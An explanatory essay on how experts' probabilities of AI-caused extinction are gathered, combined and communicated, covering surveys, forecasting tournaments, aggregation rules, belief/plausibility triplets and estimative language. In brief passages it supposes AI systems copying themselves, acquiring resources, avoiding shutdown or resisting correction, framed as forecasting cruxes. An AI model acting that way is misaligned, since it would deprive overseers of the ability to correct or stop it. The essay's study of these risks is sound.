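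Dietterich is right that the assumption is contestable, but it cannot explain the best-known figures. The three extinction questions do not include it, and the question that includes it produced the lowest mean. Van Erven is also right that the questions are vague, but making them more specific might not lower the estimates. The one wording that named a rough mechanism drew higher estimates than the others.

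Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she accepts that the forecasts are rough and may be unreliable, but argues that they disprove the claim that nobody working in AI is worried. The survey supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low.

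Worried researchers may also have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suggested that the respondents would include too many junior people and people keen to make their views heard. Grace replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result.

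The survey does not show how the 85% of people who were contacted but did not respond would have answered. AI Impacts found that women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their underrepresentation may have made the results slightly more extreme. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the newest survey because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants. If Coxon described his former colleagues correctly, including more of them would have raised the estimates.

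Selection can be much stronger among people who choose to attend a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. But the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and let people choose from ranges, such as 40–60%, instead of writing a number. They also asked it more than two years after the survey of researchers, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered.

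Selection is even more open in interviews. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. The interviews therefore do not show how common these views are among insiders.

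### Does knowing more about AI safety make experts more worried?

If the least worried experts are unfamiliar with the arguments for catastrophic risk, their low estimates might deserve less weight. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning about their familiarity with those arguments. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

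The correlation between familiarity and agreement was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and people who find the arguments weak may stop reading. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship programme, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

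Field also compared participants' opinions before and after they read a short passage. One group read a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk, while the others read warnings about advanced technology. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had caused it. Years of study might still have a larger effect than a few minutes of reading. Grace and her colleagues found that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had not.

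### Forecasters and long discussions

Forecasters with good records have generally given lower estimates than AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with experts and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate at predicting nearer events. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, their medians were 2.13% and 12%.

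Even the superforecasters considered the smaller disaster more than five times as likely as extinction. Their 0.38% estimate for extinction is also about a thirteenth of the 2023 AI Impacts median, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions. The tournament set a deadline and counted only a near-total loss of population as extinction, so lasting disempowerment did not qualify.

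The institute then tested whether discussion would bring people's estimates closer together. In 2023 it recruited eleven people who were sceptical about the danger and eleven who were concerned. Their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 0.1% and 25%, respectively. The participants spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, talking to experts and looking for the questions behind their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that by the end the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

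They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. That question covers more outcomes as well as more time, so the longer deadline does not explain all of the convergence. Still, the estimates suggest that much of the disagreement was about how soon AI could do such damage, and that a question ending in 2100 understates the sceptics'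 worry.

The institute now runs a panel of experts who repeatedly answer new questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A range of medians shows only the disagreement. For example, two experts might both give 2040 as their best guess for some achievement, while one of them thinks it could easily happen in 2030 or 2070.

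In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a disaster killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The article drew on this work to address whether AI will kill everyone, and concluded that it probably won't but that the odds are still worryingly high. A person's forecast for the 10% threshold can set an upper limit on their estimate of extinction from AI by the same date, but it cannot show how far below that limit the estimate lies.

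Some of the panel's questions concern harms other than death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This estimate, like Christiano's, is conditional.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of question format comes from a study of the general public. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risks in two ways. Some gave a probability. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

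One explanation is that people who think an event is extremely unlikely write 1% or 5% because they are used to whole percentages, and "1 in X" lets them express what they mean. Another is that the examples influence which answers seem sensible, so someone who has just read about lightning may feel that 1 in 20 would be absurd, even if they had good reasons for it. The study changed the examples and the format together, so it cannot separate these explanations. Lower answers are also not necessarily more accurate.

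It is also unclear whether AI researchers would react the same way. Grace and colleagues thought a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some degree, although quantitative training could reduce it. Grace was more doubtful in the later FAQ. She argued that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many researchers gave answers far above 5%, which are even harder to explain as failed attempts to write a tiny number. Her argument makes a millionfold error in the median unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. A direct test would assign the two formats to AI researchers at random and include common as well as rare events among the examples.

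### Combining the answers

Even when everyone has answered the same question in the same format, somebody still has to turn the answers into one number. The sceptical and concerned groups began with medians of 0.1% and 25%. Their arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 25%) / 2 = 12.55%

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 0.1% is 1 to 999 and 25% is 1 to 3. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives

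√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 1/54.7

which is a probability of about 1.8%. The arithmetic mean is seven times as high, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The arithmetic mean, 12.55%, makes sense for someone who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which, because that person should weight the two estimates equally. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same quantity and each could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

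Extreme answers also affect the two methods differently. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would barely change, from 12.55% to 12.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.8% to about 0.06%. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero.

Extreme answers have little effect on a median, but it can be unstable when people fall into two camps. Suppose twelve people say 0.1% and eleven say 25%. The median is 0.1%, but it rises to 25% if one of the twelve switches to the higher answer.

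## Can a single probability express what is known about AI catastrophe?

The mean, the median and the geometric mean each reduce many opinions to one number. Some critics think no such number should influence policy, however carefully it is calculated. Defenders answer that people have to act on some view of the danger, and that a number is the clearest way to state it. Much of the dispute comes from expecting a probability to express both how likely someone thinks catastrophe is and how much evidence they have, when it can express only the first.

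### Where could the number come from?

Anyone who gives a probability has to specify what it is a probability of. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for a defined event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, a time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. It also separates a catastrophe from the permanent loss of humanity's future. People might recover from a catastrophe, or they might lose control of their future gradually without one. The probability of permanent loss is therefore

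P(loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(loss | catastrophe) + P(loss without catastrophe)

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the chance that a catastrophe would be permanent at 20%, and the chance of gradual permanent loss without a catastrophe at 1%. Their total probability of permanent loss is 3%, less than a third of their probability of catastrophe.

Even with a clear definition, there is no standard way to calculate p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, so each estimate depends on its author's judgement about such things as how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept a probability, and argue that all three fail for AI.

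One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are called the reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

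Another way is to calculate the probability from a tested theory, as scientists can do for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects the abilities of an AI system to human extinction.

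Without either of these, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even an excellent record at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that ordinary scoring would not reveal a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks.

They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. It takes so many because the two forecasters differ only on events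 with a probability below 1%, which are one in a hundred, and even then their scores are nearly the same.

But forecasts of rare events can be tested separately from forecasts of common ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a few hundred forecasts could expose a large exaggeration. This weakens the claim that nobody could detect such exaggeration, although skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to extinction.

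Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. The logarithmic scoring rule encourages forecasters to choose the upper end of what they believe, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% to something that then happened. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss possible reasons for underestimation, on the grounds that those who want to restrict AI must justify their figures. This argument about the burden of proof cannot show which way the estimates are wrong, because that would require looking for errors in both directions.

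Their conclusion applies only to public policy. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that "an expert said 10%" isn't one. This is a strong objection to basing a law on a bare number. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and is no easier to support without a percentage.

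Gold is more concerned about how the public interprets such numbers. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations, compare earlier outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology. People who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, may assume that he has similar evidence. Gold notes that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold accepts that credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants researchers to explain publicly how things could go wrong, without attaching a number.

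His advice would prevent one misunderstanding but create another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both truthfully say "AI poses serious risks", and a listener could not tell their estimates apart. Publishing the number with a statement that it is a personal judgement would be more direct.

Exchanging estimates can also replace discussion of the danger. Two people can say "10%" and "1%" to each other and feel that they have debated AI risk without mentioning what might go wrong or what anyone could do about it. This doesn't have to happen, as the report by Rosenberg and colleagues shows. Its sceptical and concerned participants began with numbers and spent eight weeks looking for the reasons behind them. After Hubinger's post, by contrast, much of the public argument was about the figure itself. Whether an estimate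 leads to serious discussion seems to depend on whether anyone asks its author to explain it.

### What a credence can do

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues for assigning probabilities to events that happen at most once. Alexander gives the example of engineers who conclude that people probably won't reach Mars by 2050. Their conclusion is useful, but a space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" covers both. Adding phrases such as "very unlikely" and "extraordinarily unlikely" helps only if everybody agrees on what they mean. A percentage gives the engineers a hundred options that people can compare directly.

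His next argument concerns the complaint that a number claims too much knowledge. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases:

1. The coin is fair.
2. The coin may be biased, but nobody knows towards which side.
3. The "coin" is some unknown process whose outcomes somebody has divided arbitrarily into "heads" and "tails".

The answer is 50% each time, although we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it, which people can ask about separately. Ordinary language works the same way. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, though dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and the second rests only on the fact that nobody has ever suggested a link.

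Alexander also argues that good forecasters' probabilities are useful even when the event is unique. When Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, people who plan around 17% should do better over many such questions than people who plan around a random number. If someone insists that 17% isn't a real probability because the event can't be repeated, he would call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

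This defeats the objection that a one-off event cannot have a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite one of his essays and largely agree with him on that point. It also answers the objection that any percentage is falsely precise, at least where forecasters receive regular feedback. But his best evidence comes from questions that get settled, and nobody can show in the same way that 20% is a better estimate than 2% for extinction by AI. His reply to Gold's complaint would be that listeners should ask how much evidence supports the estimate. That is reasonable in a conversation, but difficult for someone reading a headline.

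Alexander's treatment of complete ignorance is weaker. He writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that we find this absurd only because we know quite a lot, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the 50% depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. If we divide it into extinction, permanent disempowerment, stagnation and prosperity, the same reasoning gives extinction 25%, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

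Another argument for credences doesn't depend on their accuracy. Governments and companies have to choose whether to keep building AI or wait, and either choice implies a view of the probability of catastrophe. If waiting removes the risk and does a hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe would, for example, it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 1%. A government that refuses to estimate the probability still acts as if it were below 1% if it keeps building, or above 1% if it imposes a pause.

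In this case, a decision-maker needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1%, not whether it is 7% or 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. If such policies are enough, nobody needs p(doom) to choose them. But the policies people argue about most, such as a pause, are worthwhile at some probabilities and harmful at others.

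A change in someone's estimate can be informative even if the estimate itself isn't. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. A reader who doubted the 34% could still see that people following the question now thought an invasion was much more likely. Words such as "possible" would have fitted both dates and hidden the change. This is only one success, though, and it is easy to pick out afterwards.

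The size of a change in someone's probability estimate also shows what they expected. If a serious AI accident moves one forecaster from 1% to 8% and another from 30% to 31%, the accident probably surprised the first and fit what the second already believed. The comparison works only if the same people answer the same question each time.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks people should ask for more than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he illustrates why with a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and we know nothing about the other three.

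We have seen three of the die's six sides, and one of them has a star. Lohn puts the certainty that the next roll will show a star at 1/6, because we know of only one star among the six sides. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack a star and up to four could have one. For the probability, we might guess that the hidden sides are similar to the ones we have seen and say 1/3. All three answers are reasonable, and they differ because we don't know what is on the hidden sides.

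Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet, [C, N, I]:

- C is certainty that the event will happen, in this case 1/6.
- N is certainty that it won't, in this case 2/6.
- I is ignorance, in this case 3/6.

The strength of the evidence for the event (C), the strength of the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I) add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or 1 − N. If there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

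The mathematics behind Lohn's triplet comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. As *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains, ordinary probability assigns a weight to each outcome, while their theory assigns weights, called masses, to sets of outcomes. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, some of the mass can go to the set that contains both. That mass is the ignorance in Lohn's triplet, because it favours neither outcome.

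Lohn gets a probability from a triplet by ignoring I and dividing C by C + N. For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3. He then considers the 25% that the concerned group in the Rosenberg study first gave for an existential catastrophe. That figure could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], because 0.25 / 1 = 0.25, or equally from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25.

A person with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is as likely as drawing one particular card from four. A person with the second has almost no evidence either way, and the little they have counts three to one against catastrophe. The second person's Plausibility is 0.997, compared with 0.25 for the first. A government might start preparing for a known danger in the first case and pay for research in the second, but it can't tell from "25%" alone which case it is in.

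The same method shows how people with very different probabilities might have the same Belief. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this. Nobody asked them, and the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs also differed.

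The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of his proposal. He could have chosen another. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets suggested that people who have to make a decision should use what he called the pignistic probability, which divides any mass on a set equally among its members. With two outcomes, that is C + I/2. The two methods give very different results:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | C + I/2 |
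|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Smets's method gives 25% and about 50% for the two triplets that Lohn treats as equally probable. The last row shows a worse problem. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" may mean that they have some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, but his formula turns that cautious position into a probability of 100%. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. The triplet itself remains useful because Belief and Plausibility do not depend on this formula, but claims that a given triplet "means" a given p(doom) call for caution.

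It is also unclear how anyone would measure I for advanced AI. With a die, we can count the unseen faces. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but nobody knows how much is necessary for advanced AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The economist Frank Knight described cases in which we can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. John Kay and Mervyn King use "radical uncertainty" for cases in which we can't even list all the events. The half-seen die fits Knight's description, but AI may involve radical uncertainty, like a die with an unknown number of faces.

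Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had less practice estimating them than probabilities. He found no earlier use of them for AI risk. He recommends that policymakers continue to ask experts for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Experts could usefully answer both questions in words, which would avoid much of the trouble with the formulas.

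Plausibility could mislead if people quoted it alone. For someone with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible, which would make an alarming headline, but the absence of a catastrophe is 99.9% plausible. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but someone advertising AI could cite the 99.9% figure with just as much support.

### Combining experts who conflict

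Experts disagree about AI, so a useful alternative to probability must have some way to combine their opinions. Lohn demonstrates two rules with imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. In one of his examples they have no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their figures gives

- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
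- conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's estimate because the rule treats them as independent sources who have both found strong evidence against catastrophe. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance. The combined triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

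If whatever the experts didn't assign to catastrophe was ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. These don't conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The experts' certainty of catastrophe is the same as before, but an analyst who guesses wrongly about the remainder could be wrong by a factor of eight or more. An analyst therefore can't safely turn a published p(doom) into a triplet without asking its author what the remainder represents.

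If we assume no ignorance, Dempster's rule combines the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% into about 0.03%, which is lower than either estimate. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.025% and a Plausibility of about 25%, which at least preserves the disagreement. Neither rule fits well, because both assume independent evidence and the two groups had read and discussed the same arguments. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for people who interpret the same evidence differently. With no ignorance and equal weights, it gives the same 1.8% as the geometric mean of the odds.

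Dempster's rule can also produce strange results when sources conflict sharply. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known example, and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through its numbers. In a version about AI, one expert gives 90% to a takeover by AI and 10% to an engineered pandemic. Another gives 90% to no disaster and 10% to the pandemic. The conflict between them is 0.99. The pandemic is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although both considered it unlikely. Yager's rule gives it 1% and assigns the other 99% to ignorance.

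Dempster's rule can be defended here because each expert gave 0% to the outcome the other thought most likely. If both were right about what is impossible, only the pandemic would remain. But people rarely mean 0% literally, and the result is sensitive to small changes. If each expert moves one percentage point from their own most likely outcome to the other's, the rule gives the pandemic 36% instead of 100%. *DSmT* reports that Haenni, another defender of the rule, called Zadeh's example misleading, but it objects that Haenni resolved only a modified version of it.

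Zadeh's example needs at least three outcomes, so it cannot arise with Lohn's simple triplets. It can arise once analysts distinguish between kinds of catastrophe, which a serious analysis of AI would have to do. Dempster's rule can also fail in a different way with only two outcomes. If one expert is certain of catastrophe and another is certain that there won't be one, the conflict is total and the rule gives no result, as *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* points out.

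One remedy is to trust the experts less. In Lohn's example, an analyst rates both imaginary experts as 30% reliable and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance. The two rules then nearly agree, with Beliefs of 7.8% and 7.6%. The same discount would reduce the Belief in a pandemic in Zadeh's example from 100% to about 5% under Dempster's rule. However, *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't fix the rule when the conflict remains high, and that there is no theory for determining in advance when to trust its result. For AI, it is also hard to see what record could justify 30% rather than 10% or 60%.

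### Ranges and the decisions they leave open

A simpler alternative is to give a range, such as 1% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the underlying theory, which represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each have an exact view. The range runs from the lowest probability to the highest. A single triplet can also be read as a range from Belief to Plausibility, although this reading can fail when the triplet combines conflicting sources.

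A range can represent preferences that no single probability can. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that the probability of blue is below 1/3, and the second that it is above 1/3. These people may prefer known odds, and their choices make sense if their probability for blue is a range from 0 to 2/3. Someone could likewise treat a 10% risk of extinction based on ignorance differently from a 10% risk based on good data.

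But ranges make some decisions harder. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Bet A is attractive only if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% therefore has no clear reason to accept either, and on many theories may refuse both, giving up a certain $5. They could avoid this by betting as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then they would be basing their decision on a single probability instead of a range.

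Chandler replied that at least one version of the theory satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged that one kind of decision rule for probability ranges does forbid refusing both bets, but critics have found that it leads to odd choices in other cases. The example therefore shows that a range needs a decision rule, and that the choice of rule can matter as much as the range, but it doesn't prove that a rational person must have exact probabilities.

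For AI, the decision may depend on which rule is used to act on a range of probabilities. If waiting is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, a range of 5% to 40% justifies waiting and a range of 0.01% to 0.5% justifies building. The range of 0.1% to 99.7%, from the triplet with so much ignorance, justifies neither, because a government that acts on the lower end will build and one that acts on the upper end will wait. This returns to the argument about the burden of proof, since using Belief, the lower end, favours those who demand proof of danger, while using Plausibility, the upper end, favours those who demand proof of safety. If there is time, it may be better to do more research first, though that choice also has disadvantages.

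A range of probabilities can also widen, or not move at all, in response to evidence. Suppose researchers find something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone with a range of 1% to 50% should update to about 9% to 91%, which is higher but also wider. Someone who began with 0% to 100%, to be as humble as possible, will still have 0% to 100% after any evidence short of proof. Philosophers call this belief inertia. To be useful for learning about AI risk, a range therefore has to exclude some probabilities from the start.

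The width of a probability range does not reliably show how much evidence there is. If two reliable witnesses contradict each other, the range can be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. When a forecaster publishes "1% to 20%", readers also need to know whether the range describes the spread of expert opinion, one person's uncertainty or different assumptions about what governments will do.

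A forecaster can convey the amount of evidence behind a single probability by saying how much new evidence would change it. Suppose two people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. One has seen it land heads 50 times in 100 tosses, while the other has seen no tosses and considers every possible bias equally likely. If the coin then lands heads, the first person's probability rises to 50.5% and the second's to 67%. Philosophers call the first estimate more resilient. For AI, a forecaster might say that the risk is 10% now, but would be 30% if independent tests found by 2030 that leading models resist correction, and 5% if they did not. Those figures are consistent if the forecaster gives the bad result a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The 20% forecast can be checked against the test results in 2030, even though the 10% may be impossible to score.

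## Do readers understand words, numbers and ranges as the author meant them?

A forecaster can choose a probability carefully and still mislead readers who take the text to mean a different one. This happens most easily with verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases such as "likely" used in place of numbers. In the best-known example, from American intelligence, even the people who had approved a phrase disagreed about what it meant.

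### A serious possibility

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a confidential essay for a CIA journal.

A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. That shook the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One said about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest were in between.

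He was more troubled by the disagreement within the Board than by outsiders' misunderstanding. This was the Board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether its members had spent months agreeing on phrases without agreeing on the judgements behind them. A committee can easily agree on vague wording because each member can read their own odds into it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale. Their first version had eleven phrases, but they decided that the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. The second had five:

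| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The scale left out "possible". Analysts were to use the word only for something important that was neither certain nor impossible, and whose odds they could not estimate. They were never to strengthen it with an adjective such as "serious". The same rule applied to "could", "may" and "might".

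Kent noticed that "could" had a second meaning. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" might mean only that they were able to, without any evidence that they were doing so. Hubinger's statement that "AI could kill all humans" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that a future system would be capable of killing everyone, or that there is a real chance it will. Hubinger resolved the ambiguity by adding a percentage.

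On Kent's scale, however, a 10% chance counts as "almost certainly not". If Hubinger had written that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone within a decade, he could have meant the same 10%, and few people would have been alarmed. Kent himself pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant. He saw that an analyst who calls it "improbable" will sound much more negative than intended, but the only remedy he offered was to use a few more words.

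Some of Kent's colleagues opposed the whole idea. He called them "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself. They thought that writing about uncertain affairs could convey only a general impression, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the author defines it.

Kent never persuaded the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary, though a survey by his colleague David Wark suggests they might have needed one. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

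### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does have a fixed vocabulary. These are its main terms for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
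| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors can also write "extremely likely" for at least 95%, "more likely than not" for above 50%, and "extremely unlikely" for at most 5%.

Many of the ranges overlap. A probability of 97% is both "likely" and "very likely", so an author who writes "likely" has only committed to a probability of at least 66%. A reader might reasonably assume that an author who believed 97% would have chosen the stronger term. Other organisations also define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO.

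The IPCC's second scale is for confidence. Authors consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is not a probability, so a geologist with a long record of eruptions might have high confidence that a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting this year. Lohn's measure of ignorance is roughly a numerical version of this scale.

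IPCC authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. If AI researchers followed that rule, they would probably give AI-caused extinction a low confidence rating and no likelihood, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. That might satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, but not a government that has to decide whether to pause AI development.

### How readers interpret the climate terms

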